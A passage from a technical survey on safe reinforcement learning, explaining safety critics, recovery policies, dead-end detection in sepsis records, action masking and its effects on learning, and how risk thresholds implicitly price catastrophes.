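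As with probabilistic shields, a threshold on single actions lets small risks add up, so Goodall and Belardinelli divide the total allowed risk among the steps. To keep the risk of a 100-step episode below 10%, for example, their method can set the threshold at 0.1% per step. They proved that the total risk then stays within the limit if the risk estimates are correct and the agent starts in a safe enough state. Correct estimates are hard for a learned critic to produce, since it takes thousands of trials to tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

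### Risk depends on what the agent does later

The fast pull has a risk of 22.5% only because the robot acts at random once the stack wobbles. If it always held still, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, and the fast pull would pass the test. To calculate risk for the safest possible later behaviour, the recursion uses the lowest risk among the next actions instead of the average:

risk*(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) × γ_risk × E[min risk*(s′, a′) over all a′]

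| State and action | Risk if later actions are random | Risk if later actions are as safe as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, slow pull | 4.5% | 1% |
| Steady, fast pull | 22.5% | 5% |
| Wobbling, hold still | 10% | 10% |
| Wobbling, pull on | 80% | 80% |

As Goodall and Belardinelli point out, an action that passes the threshold under any particular policy also passes under the safest one. A critic for the current policy can therefore be stricter than a critic for the safest policy, but not more lenient.

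The lower figures are right only if the agent acts safely later. In the example it does, because once the stack wobbles, the pruner removes the option to keep pulling. But if continuing to pull had a risk of 14%, it would be below the 15% threshold and the pruner would allow it. A robot that pulled fast and then kept pulling would then run a risk of 7% instead of 5%.

Srinivasan and colleagues took a middle course and trained their critic on the pruned agent's behaviour. Using all the training data would have included the reckless policies of the early stages, and even a cautious action looks dangerous if reckless ones follow it. In the block example, a robot whose pruner removes the option to keep pulling always holds still when the stack wobbles. A critic trained on this behaviour gives the fast pull a risk of 5%, so the pruner stops removing it.

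The method is action pruning in the strict sense. The agent first practises in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator, and keeps the critic when it moves to a new task. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects with a robotic hand, agents with the critic had substantially fewer accidents on the new task than agents trained by standard methods.

### Recovery RL and its successors

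In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used a safety critic to switch control of a robot between two policies. The task policy learns only to do the task, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the critic's risk estimate. At each step the task policy proposes an action. The robot carries out that action if its estimated risk is at or below the threshold, and otherwise takes an action from the recovery policy, so the method is a form of action replacement.

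The critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded accidents before the task policy starts to act. Thananjeyan and colleagues caused these accidents on purpose, for example by placing the agent in various parts of the environment in the navigation tasks and steering it into the nearest obstacle. The recordings do not have to include successful attempts at the task.

The Recovery RL paper compares its method with five others that put safety into the training objective or the reward. Each method's score was its number of successes divided by its number of violations, with 1 added to each. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored between 2 and 20 times as high as the next best method. On a real surgical robot arm, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it scored 3 times as high, though with only three runs per method. All the methods with a safety critic learned from the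 same recorded accidents, so the differences came from how each method used the critic. One of the five, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, combines pruning with a penalty in the training objective, so the comparison doesn't show whether replacing dangerous actions is better than pruning alone.

In a task where the arm had to pull a block out from among others, performance fell sharply without training on the recordings beforehand. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy once the task began did much less harm. The agents normally had 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough.

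In most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) addresses this by training the main policy to stay in states where recovery is likely to work. On a simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable recovery policy, 91.3% of recoveries succeeded, compared with 70.4% without this training. On two other robots, whose recovery policies were reliable, the training made almost no difference.

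In *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a critic estimates an action's risk and how much evidence supports that estimate. A recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high or there is too little evidence. Shithil and Liu trained this policy on demonstrations of a person steering the robot away from near-accidents, because a robot learning to recover by trial and error would have to practice where mistakes do the most harm. In two simulated tasks and a real one, plugging in a USB connector, the method had between 13.4% and 57.1% fewer unsafe events than recovery methods that use only a risk estimate.

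*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies a critic for the safest later behaviour to a humanoid robot with 29 joints that must keep its whole body out of an area representing a person. The critic predicts how far the robot will intrude at worst rather than the probability that it will intrude, and a second network corrects the actions that fail this test. In 4,096 simulated walks, the robot entered the area about 800 times without the filter and about twice with it, and it kept 97% of its reward. A simpler hand-built filter was just as safe but kept only 86% to 90%.

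When someone pushed the simulated robot, it stayed out of the area in 85% of trials with the filter and 22% without. Some pushes left it no safe action, but the critic could still rank its options because it measures the size of the intrusion. A critic that returns a risk of 100% for every option cannot rank them. The robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person. Neither this method nor Shithil and Liu's has a formal guarantee.

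### Dead ends in medical records

Doctors cannot give patients dangerous treatments so that a critic can learn from the deaths. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for dead ends in existing hospital records. They used the records to identify dangerous treatments rather than to find the best one, which would require knowing what every alternative leads to.

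The method learns two value functions without a discount. The first, Q_D, uses a reward of −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step. The second, Q_R, uses a reward of +1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Both are values under the best possible later treatment, so −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death still achievable after treatment a. Q_D is therefore risk* from the block example with the sign reversed. A state is a dead end exactly when Q_D is −1 for every treatment.

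If every patient either recovers or dies and both functions are exact, Q_R is 1 + Q_D. The second function is still useful because learned estimates contain errors. Fatemi and colleagues trained the two networks separately and flagged a treatment only if both gave a bad value.

They also proved a rule for how often a policy may choose a treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This limit prunes the treatment only when death is certain. When the risk estimates were learned, Fatemi and colleagues used fixed thresholds instead.

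The first test of the idea was in LifeGate, a gridworld with a "life gate" to reach and "death gates" to avoid. Part of the grid is a dead-end zone. An agent that enters it can keep choosing actions for a random number of steps, but it always ends up at a death gate. After most of the training, the learned values of Q_D and Q_R were about −1 and 0, respectively, in nearly every cell of the zone. Thresholds of −0.7 for Q_D and 0.7 for Q_R separated the zone from the rest of the grid with only a few errors.

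The hospital data covered 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. For each four-hour period, the records listed 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. A treatment got a red flag if Q_D was at most −0.25 and Q_R at most 0.75, and a yellow flag if they were at most −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a patient's state, the program compared the median Q_D and Q_R across all 25 treatments with the same thresholds, because the best of 25 uncertain estimates is likely to be too optimistic.

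Fatemi and colleagues set aside a fifth of the patients for testing. In this group, more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death had a red flag, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours before death, 2.7% of the patients who died were already in a red-flag state, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. About a third of those who died spent more than eight consecutive hours under a red flag, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

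The estimates typically began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, as doctors sharply increased the doses of both treatments. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline, since the critic rated other treatments as safer. But doctors also give higher doses to patients who are getting worse, and records alone cannot fully separate the two explanations. The flags predict death, but nobody tested whether withholding the flagged treatments would prevent it. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags to rule out treatments without a doctor's judgement.

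### Looking at the worst cases instead of the average

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) argued that an average can hide rare but terrible outcomes. Their version learns the whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment and then computes the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 10%.

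If death has a value of −1 and survival a value of 0, a treatment with a 5% risk of death has an average value of −0.05. The worst 10 of 100 cases are 5 deaths and 5 survivals, so their average is −0.5. At a 10% risk of death, the worst 10 cases are all deaths, and their average is −1.

If the learned distributions were exact, a threshold of −0.5 on this measure would flag the same treatments as a 5% threshold on ordinary risk. A designer could get the same effect by lowering the original method's threshold, so the new method can improve on the old one only by learning better estimates.

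Killian and colleagues ran two bad policies 10,000 times in LifeGate, and the new method gave warnings three steps earlier on average. On the records of 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer database, it gave warnings about ten hours earlier on average. It also flagged survivors earlier, so part of the gain came from flagging all patients sooner.

The methods were compared over all possible thresholds to separate the effect of better estimates from that of a lower threshold. The measure can be read as the chance that a random patient who died has a higher risk score than a random survivor, so guessing would score 0.5. The original method scored 0.66 and the new one 0.79. The new method also includes a training penalty that makes the critic more pessimistic about treatments missing from the data. Adding only this penalty to the original method raised its score to 0.77, as did learning the distributions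 without the penalty. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without considering the worst cases.

### Why learned critics make mistakes

A critic learns to predict failures from examples of them, but a good pruner makes those examples rare. If one step in 10,000 leads to a failure and each training batch contains 100 steps, only about one batch in 100 contains a failure. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* that a critic trained on such data can forget the failures it saw earlier.

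Their remedy is to store unsafe examples separately and draw a fixed share of every batch from them. Fatemi and colleagues did something similar, adding the last recorded step of two patients who died to every 62 ordinary examples. This oversampling makes critics that classify states as safe or unsafe overestimate the risk. If 1% of states lead to failure but half the training examples do, a state with an average risk of 1% gets an estimate of about 50%. The designers can no longer read the critic's output as a probability, so they have to choose the threshold by testing it on separate data.

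The agent's behaviour also changes as it learns, so a critic may have to judge actions unlike those in its data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot that handles a bag. Data from a cautious safety policy may not include grasping the bag or dragging it along the table, but a critic trained only on that data must judge those actions when the robot does its job. A critic also needs examples of the actions the agent would take to escape danger. When Zhang and colleagues left out the data from their backup policy in a simple braking task, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 84% on average, with large differences between repetitions. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) limits how far the policy can change in one update, which keeps the new behaviour close to the data but also limits how fast the agent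 can improve.

A critic has to extrapolate in states unlike any in its data, and can easily underestimate the risk there. A critic that assumes the safest later behaviour also tends to underestimate risk because it takes the lowest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose three actions all have a true risk of 30% and the critic estimates 20%, 30% and 40%. The recursion passes 20% back to the previous state, even though the estimates are correct on average. Fatemi and colleagues expected this kind of error in their own networks and noted that it leads to fewer false alarms but more missed dangers.

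### Pessimistic critics and what they cost

One remedy is to make the critic deliberately overestimate risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term to the training objective that raises the risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the data. The two effects roughly cancel for actions that are common in both, but if the policy would choose an action that is not in the data, its estimate is only raised. The agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy and discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. In five simulated robot tasks, this method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

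Another approach is to train several critics from different random starting points. Their estimates tend to differ more where they have little data. If five critics estimate the risk of an action at 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 30%, the average is 8.4%, so a pruner with a 10% threshold would allow the action. A pruner that uses the highest estimate would remove it. Ju and colleagues use a milder version that averages the few most pessimistic estimates. In their tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the estimated safety dropped before the robot fell, and the critics' estimates differed more in unfamiliar conditions.

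Using several critics to judge risk requires more computation and causes more false alarms. Every critic has to evaluate every proposed action, which matters for a robot that must react many times a second. For this reason, Shithil and Liu designed their critic to produce its measure of evidence in a single pass. A pruner that blocks every unfamiliar action can also leave the agent with too little data, as can the robust shield of Brorholt and colleagues.

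Researchers disagree on what to do when a critic's estimate is uncertain. Shithil and Liu's method intervenes more readily in that case. Ju and colleagues also use pessimistic estimates, but their filter makes weaker corrections when the critics' estimates differ, because the same critics determine the correction's size and direction.

Looking further ahead can also make a critic too cautious. Ju and colleagues' critic predicts whether the robot will stay upright for a set number of steps. Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and intervened too often, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate.

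### Imagining the outcome first

A program can learn a model of the environment and use it to predict where an action leads, instead of learning risk directly. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained four such models and a group of classifiers that recognise catastrophic states from human labels. Before each action, the program simulates several steps of the agent's current policy in every model. At each simulated step, it averages the predicted probability of catastrophe over the models and classifiers. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, the program uses a planner to search the learned models for a safer action and carries that out instead.

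Simulated look-ahead was tested on a puck that has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version, the puck can stop within a single step. In the other, its top speed is 0.025 and it can slow down by only 0.002 per step, so stopping from top speed takes 13 steps. A comparison method that judged only the next step, based on the human-trained classifiers of Saunders and colleagues, worked in the first version but not in the second, just as a one-step check fails for a car approaching a wall. With look-ahead, the puck had almost no catastrophes in either version. Look-ahead also led to fewer catastrophes than the one-step method on a robot arm and on two tasks with a four-legged robot.

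The look-ahead must cover at least the time the agent needs to avoid the danger, so the designers must know roughly how long that is. Beyond that length, more steps added computation but prevented few further catastrophes. Errors in the models can matter more than the length of the look-ahead. According to Shithil and Liu, learned models of robots handling objects tend to be too optimistic in unfamiliar situations, so they can predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action. Using several models helps only partly when the program averages their predictions. If one of the four models puts the chance of a catastrophe at 100% and the other three put it at zero, the average is 25%, and the program allows the action if its threshold is higher than that.

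People spent about three hours labeling examples for the puck and the robot arm and about five for the four-legged robot. To collect enough examples in that time, Xu and colleagues started some episodes close to the obstacles and withheld the penalty for hitting them, so that the agent would not learn to avoid them too soon. They suggest that existing records of accidents could replace much of this work.

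## What does removing actions do to the agent's learning?

An agent learns from the actions it takes and the rewards that follow, so a pruner also changes what the agent learns. Masking an action keeps it out of the agent's experience. Rejecting an action usually adds a penalty to that experience, and replacing one adds the result of an action the agent did not choose. These differences affect how fast the agent learns and whether it stays safe if someone switches the pruner off.

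### How a mask works inside a policy network

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network that outputs one score for each action. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(score of a) / Σ exp(score of b), summed over all actions b

The network has a fixed number of outputs, so a program removes an action by setting its score to minus infinity, or in practice to a huge negative number, before applying the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the removed action gets probability zero and the probabilities of the others sum to 1. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three actions that each have a score of 1 and therefore a probability of 1/3. Removing the third action raises the probability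 of the other two to 1/2 each.

Policy gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimization, train the network by making actions more likely when high returns follow them. For each step, the program works out how the logarithm of the chosen action's probability depends on each score, and multiplies the result by the return. With a softmax, this gives 1 − π(a) for the chosen action and −π(b) for every other action b. If the agent in the example takes the first action and the return is 1, the scores move in these directions:

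| | First action (taken) | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Mask removes the third action | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proved that the update with a mask is still a correct policy gradient. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the network's weights. Masking meets this requirement because, in any given state, it either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The update therefore improves the expected return of the masked policy, meaning the agent together with its pruner, but may not improve what the agent would do without the pruner.

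The proof requires the program to use the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to update the policy. Huang and Ontañón also tried choosing actions with the masked probabilities but updating with the unmasked ones. The agents still learned, but their policies changed much more from one update to the next. On the largest map in the experiment, they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the correct version.

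Methods that learn Q-values need a similar change. They update Q(s, a) towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, and Krasowski and colleagues take this maximum over the safe actions only. In the lava gridworld, the agent in cell 33 wrongly estimated 0.8 for moving right, which is masked, and 0.7 for moving down. If γ is 0.9, the value of moving from cell 34 to cell 33 should be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Including the masked action in the maximum gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 instead. The error would persist, because the agent never moves right from cell 33 and so never corrects its estimate.

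### What happens when the pruner is switched off

The zero in the table above means that the agent does not learn to avoid the removed action. No experience in that state lowers the action's score, and updates from other states may raise it. This does not matter while the pruner is running. Similarly, Alshiekh and colleagues note that when a shield replaces unsafe actions without punishing the agent for them, the learned policy may well contain unsafe actions, but the shield always corrects them.

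Huang and Ontañón tested what happens without the mask in a simple strategy game. The agent has to send a worker to harvest resources and bring them back to a base, for a total reward of 40. At each step it picks a cell of the map and gives an order to the unit there, but usually only two cells contain a unit it can command. The mask removes the other cells from its choices. The table compares agents trained with the mask to agents trained without it that received a penalty for invalid orders. The penalty results shown are the best among four penalty sizes, including zero.

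| Map size | Mask in training and testing | Mask in training only | Penalty, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

The agents kept some of their skill without the mask, and on the larger maps they did far better than those trained with a penalty. On the largest map, though, about 150 of their orders in each game of at most 200 steps went to cells without a usable unit. Such an order only wastes a turn in this game, but beside a lava pit, a single action that the mask would have blocked could be catastrophic.

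In a harder game, agents trained with a mask kept almost none of their performance without it. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Their mask removed moves into lava and pointless actions, such as crafting a tool without materials. With the mask, three types of network reached average returns of 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6. When the researchers removed the mask after training, all three averages fell to −0.9.

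Zabounidis and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's last hidden layer, which encodes the state. In agents trained with a mask, this encoding was nearly the same whether an action was valid or not, with a correlation of about 0.8 or more. The mask already separated valid actions from invalid ones, so training did not require the network to represent the difference.

Their remedy is to train the network to predict the mask as an extra task, giving more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour more. The agent then uses the predicted mask when the true one is no longer available. The best network scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with its own predictions, about the same as a network trained without any mask (43.9). The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is enough for a game. In a safety application, the predictor would be a learned pruner with all the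 weaknesses of a safety critic, and the remaining 1% could include the dangerous cases.

Another approach is to withdraw the pruner gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time. The agent then occasionally takes a forbidden action, receives a bad reward, and learns to avoid the action without the shield. Because the agent learns from real violations, this makes sense only if some violations are tolerable and the shield is stricter than it needs to be.

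### Rejection with a penalty

A penalty for each blocked action can teach the agent to avoid the action without ever carrying it out. In the lava gridworld of Abel and colleagues, a blocked move right leaves the agent in cell 33 with a reward of −200, and a Q-learning agent updates on this as it would on any other experience. If γ is 0.9 and the agent's highest estimate in cell 33 is still its mistaken 0.8 for moving right, the target for that move is −200 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about −199.3. An update that moves the estimate halfway to the target lowers it from 0.8 to about −99, so a single rejection is enough to make the agent avoid the move. The agent behaves correctly, although it has falsely learned that the lava cell is a wall that carries a penalty for moving into it.

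Abel and colleagues tested this method in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong. Catcher has no catastrophes, so they created one by giving the agent a large negative reward whenever the paddle moved faster than a speed limit. A program blocked any action that would have broken the limit. The agent was a neural network trained with trust region policy optimization, a policy gradient method, and the researchers averaged the results over 16 trials.

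The pruned agent did much better early on. After 400,000 actions, the unpruned agent had learned to avoid high speeds and performed almost as well, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse. Pruning therefore improved returns during learning much more than it improved the final policy. The false observations from blocked actions did not visibly harm learning. The test was easy for the pruning program, though, because it could check the speed directly and never had to look ahead.

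An unpruned agent does not always catch up with a pruned one. Pranger and Könighofer also trained agents in a gridworld where an adversary tries to catch them before they reach the goal. With a mask that permitted no avoidable risk, the agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept away from the adversary. Without the mask, it never learned to evade the adversary properly, so its reward stayed low and the number of catches kept rising.

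In Taxi, pruning was used only to speed up learning. The board had 10 by 10 cells and one passenger. An agent that can drop the passenger anywhere may have to learn about 10,000 combinations of taxi and passenger positions. If the pruner blocks every wrong drop-off, the passenger is either waiting at the start or in the taxi, which leaves about 200 combinations. Pruning helped R-MAX more than Q-learning. R-MAX treats anything it has not tried as highly rewarding, so it explores everything it can reach. With pruning, it solved the task after a few episodes.

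Penalizing blocked actions does not reliably make an agent safe without its shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a version of Snake with an enemy snake. Every 10,000 training steps, it ran each agent's current policy for 1,000 games with the shield off. Agents trained without a shield avoided violations better than those trained with one, even when each blocked action carried a 100-point penalty. The suggested explanation is that the shield intervenes well before the danger. An unshielded agent experiences the crash itself, whereas a shielded agent is penalized for an action that might have led to a crash several steps later, and that connection is harder to learn.

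### How penalties can suppress useful actions

Penalties failed on the larger maps in Huang and Ontañón's experiment partly because a randomly chosen cell there rarely contains a usable unit. The chance is one in eight on the 4 × 4 map but one in 288 on the 24 × 24 map, so on the larger map the agent collects hundreds of penalties before it does anything useful. The size of the penalty was also hard to set. With a penalty of −1, agents on the smallest map stopped giving invalid orders but also got no reward, because they had stopped exploring.

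Zabounidis and colleagues identified another cause, which they call valid action suppression. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". At first it tries actions at random. "Descend" does nothing in the corridor, so each update there lowers its score. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, and an untrained network represents the top of the staircase much like the rest of the corridor. The updates therefore lower the score of "descend" at the staircase too, before the agent has ever been there.

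They proved a limit on the action's probability in the unvisited state s*:

π(a | s*) ≤ (1/n) × e^(−K)

Here n is the number of actions and K is the total suppression over all updates so far. With 43 actions, the probability of "descend" starts at 1/43, or 2.3%, and is at most 0.016% by the time K reaches 5. The proof assumes that the action is worse than the best valid action in every state the agent has visited, and that the network represents the new state similarly to the old ones. It also treats this representation as fixed, whereas a real network changes it during training.

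The experiments fit the theory. In Craftax, the probability of "descend" at a staircase fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 50% and 100%. Rewarding agents for spreading their probability over many actions, a common way to keep them exploring, stops the suppressed action's probability from falling too low, but it also slows learning. Training without a mask mostly delayed the agents. They recovered once they had reached enough staircases by chance, and the best of them ended with a return of 43.9, against 45.6 with a mask.

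Invalid actions in Craftax carry no penalty and only waste a turn. In the theorem, worse actions are suppressed faster, so a penalty of −200 for trying to step into lava could make a network avoid moving right even where doing so is safe and necessary. A mask prevents this because it gives the removed action no gradient, but the lack of a gradient also makes the agent dependent on the mask. An agent that stores its estimates in a table, like the Q-learning agent in Taxi, does not spread suppression between states, because each entry belongs to one state.

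### Masking, replacement and projection compared

When a safety component replaces the agent's action, the program must decide which action to learn from. Suppose the agent proposes "right", the component carries out "up", and the reward is 0. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this:

| Record | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | "right" earned 0 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | "right" earned 0 minus a penalty |
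| Executed action | "up" earned 0 |
| Both | "right" earned 0 minus a penalty, and "up" earned 0 |

They compared these records, and the three ways of intervening, on two control tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and keeping a simulated quadrotor, which could move only in a vertical plane, hovering in place while random disturbances pushed it. All methods used the same safety test, based on a control invariant set. They trained each combination with five algorithms, including continuous and discrete versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), and repeated every run ten times from different random starting points.

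No agent with a safety component ever violated the requirement, as the proof predicts. Three of the five algorithms without one still had violation rates of 94% to 96% on the quadrotor after training. On the pendulum, nearly all the methods ended with about the same reward. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest reward during training, averaged over the five algorithms. The ranking was different for individual algorithms, as these average rewards after training show (higher is better):

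| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Krasowski and colleagues give several reasons why replacement did well on average. Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one makes the agent explore the whole safe set evenly. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the agent tries the actions there far too often. These actions also tend to lead to states where fewer actions are safe, and a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with almost no choice. With soft actor-critic, another of the five algorithms, projection had to correct 52% of the agent's actions after training, while replacement had to correct only 5%.

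Masking was at a disadvantage on continuous actions because the method Krasowski and colleagues used shrinks the full range of actions to a smaller range with the same centre. If the full range is −30 to 30 and everything from −10 to 30 is safe, the agent gets only −10 to 10. It loses half of the safe actions, and its outputs are scaled down, so an output of 15 produces an action of 5. The poor results for continuous masking are therefore very limited evidence about pruning a list of discrete actions. With discrete PPO, masking also scored lower than replacement, but this is weak evidence that masking is worse because rewards varied so much between test episodes (standard deviations of about 0.15).

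Adding a constant penalty for each unsafe proposal gave the best results on average for both replacement and projection. With discrete PPO and projection, for example, the penalty raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut the share of corrected actions from 46% to 2%. Penalties did harm in the strategy game, but the agents there had no mask and wasted nearly every turn on invalid orders, whereas here the safety component always carried out a useful action in place of the unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a simple penalty may not work so well in other environments.

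Learning from the executed action did the most damage when combined with replacement and PPO. With discrete actions, the reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the component had to replace 82% of the agent's actions instead of 2%. PPO is an on-policy method, so its updates are correct only for actions chosen by the current policy, and the substitutes were chosen at random. Off-policy methods, such as deep Q-learning, can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, and they were affected much less.

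### Correcting the gradient when another controller takes over

The same problem is worse when a recovery policy controls a robot for many steps. If the program treats those steps as the main policy's own, every update pulls the main policy in the wrong direction. The usual correction is importance sampling, which weights each step by the action's probability under the main policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. This does not work if the recovery policy is deterministic and the actions are continuous, because it then has no probability density to divide by.

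*SafeExplorer* solves the problem by leaving the recovery steps out of the gradient while still counting their effect on the return:

gradient = E[ (Σ ∇ log π(a | s), summed over the steps where the main policy acted) × return ]

Suppose the main policy controls steps 1, 2 and 5 of an episode and the recovery policy controls steps 3 and 4. The update adjusts the main policy's action probabilities at steps 1, 2 and 5, using the return of the whole episode. The proof starts from the probability of the episode, which is the product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and both policies' action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the main policy's terms depend on the weights being trained, so differentiating removes the others. The recovery policy can therefore be of any kind, as long as it stays fixed and a fixed rule based on the state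 decides when it takes over.

The gradient is correct for the agent together with its safety component, as with a mask. The main policy may earn a different return on its own. The paper bounds the difference by 2r_max/(1 − γ)² × β, where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and β measures how often the main policy would leave the safe region without the safety component. If γ is 0.99, the bound is informative only when β is below 1%.

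The main policy also learns nothing from the corrected gradient about how to act in the states where the recovery policy takes over. *SafeExplorer* therefore adds a term that trains the main policy to imitate the recovery policy's successful recoveries. On a simulated four-legged robot whose recovery policy often failed, this term raised the final reward by about 2,500 points; a reward of 2,250 counted as success. On a robot with a reliable recovery policy, it slightly lowered the reward.

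On three simulated robots, the full method had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls during training than ordinary PPO and earned at least as much reward. These results depend on having a working recovery policy from the start. The researchers trained theirs separately, and the counts exclude falls from that training.

### The cost of learning an unknown mask

All these methods assume the pruner already knows which actions to remove. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, studied an agent that has to learn this by trying actions. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment with states, actions, transitions and rewards. In their model, d known numbers, called features, describe each state-action pair. The action is valid if a weighted sum of these features is positive, but the agent does not know the weights.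 Each attempt reveals the exact sum, and an invalid attempt ends the episode, so the agent loses all further reward.

Regret is the total reward the agent loses compared with an agent that knows the mask. Suppose each episode has H steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, and d is the number of features. A simple method provably loses at most about d × H in total, however long it runs. In the hardest environments, every method provably loses at least (d − 1) × H/4 once it has run for enough episodes. With 10 features and episodes of 100 steps, the worst-case loss of the best possible method is therefore between 225 and about 1,000.

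The upper limit comes from counting equations. Each time the agent tries an action whose result it could not predict, it gains one new equation for the d unknown weights. After d independent equations, it knows all the weights and therefore the whole mask. The agent thus makes at most d mistakes and loses at most one episode to each. The number of states and actions does not matter, provided that a few features describe them all. A single attempt also shows for certain whether an action is valid, so the agent has no reason to repeat a mistake. Reboul and colleagues criticise penalties because they mix this certain information with noisy rewards, so the agent has to learn it gradually.

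The simple method is optimistic, meaning it assumes an action is valid and leads to the best outcome until it learns otherwise. Reboul and colleagues show that this can be wasteful. Suppose a room has 50 doors and an episode lasts 100 steps. One door leads to the best route, which is worth 100 points. About half the others are invalid, and the rest lead to a long corridor. The corridor ends at copies of the same 50 doors, where an agent that tests a wrong one still earns 98 points.

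The optimistic agent expects every untried door to be the best one, so it keeps testing doors in the first room, where it loses 100 points for each invalid door. On average it loses about 1,200 points before it finds the right door. An agent that plans its exploration uses the corridor as soon as it has found a way in and tests the doors at the far end, where it loses two points for each, or about 150 points in total. It loses less only because it makes its mistakes at the end of the episode instead of the beginning. If opening an invalid door were a catastrophe, doing it later would be just as bad.

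## When does pruning discard the best action?

A pruner with a risk threshold removes any action whose estimated probability of causing a catastrophe exceeds the threshold, regardless of what the agent would gain from the action or how bad the catastrophe would be. It can therefore remove the best action even when the estimate is exactly right.

### A risky action worth taking

Suppose an agent has two actions. The safe one always pays 1. The risky one pays 10 with probability 0.98 and causes a catastrophe that costs L with probability 0.02. The expected reward of the risky action is

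0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × L = 9.8 − 0.02L

Suppose a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 9.8 − 0.02L on average, where L is the penalty for a catastrophe that the risky action causes 2% of the time. The risky action is better when L is below 440. If the catastrophe is a broken gripper with a penalty of 100, the risky action is worth 7.8 on average, nearly eight times as much as the safe one. If it is an injury to which the designers assign a penalty of 5,000, the risky action is worth −90.2. A pruner that removes any action with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe removes the risky action in both cases.

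The threshold therefore contains a hidden judgement of how bad the catastrophe is, even if the designers never chose a value for L. An action with a risk of exactly 1% is as good as the safe one if

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × L = 1

which gives L = 890. With these rewards, a 1% threshold separates good risks from bad ones only if the catastrophe costs 890. If the risky action pays 2 instead of 10, the same threshold corresponds to a cost of 98, and if it pays 100, to a cost of 9,800. A designer who uses one threshold everywhere in effect puts a different price on the same catastrophe in different states.

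L also has to include the rewards the agent can no longer earn after a catastrophe. Suppose the agent expects to earn 1 at each of the next 499 steps, and a catastrophe would end the episode. The agent would then lose 499 in reward even if the catastrophe did no other damage, so it should choose the safe action.

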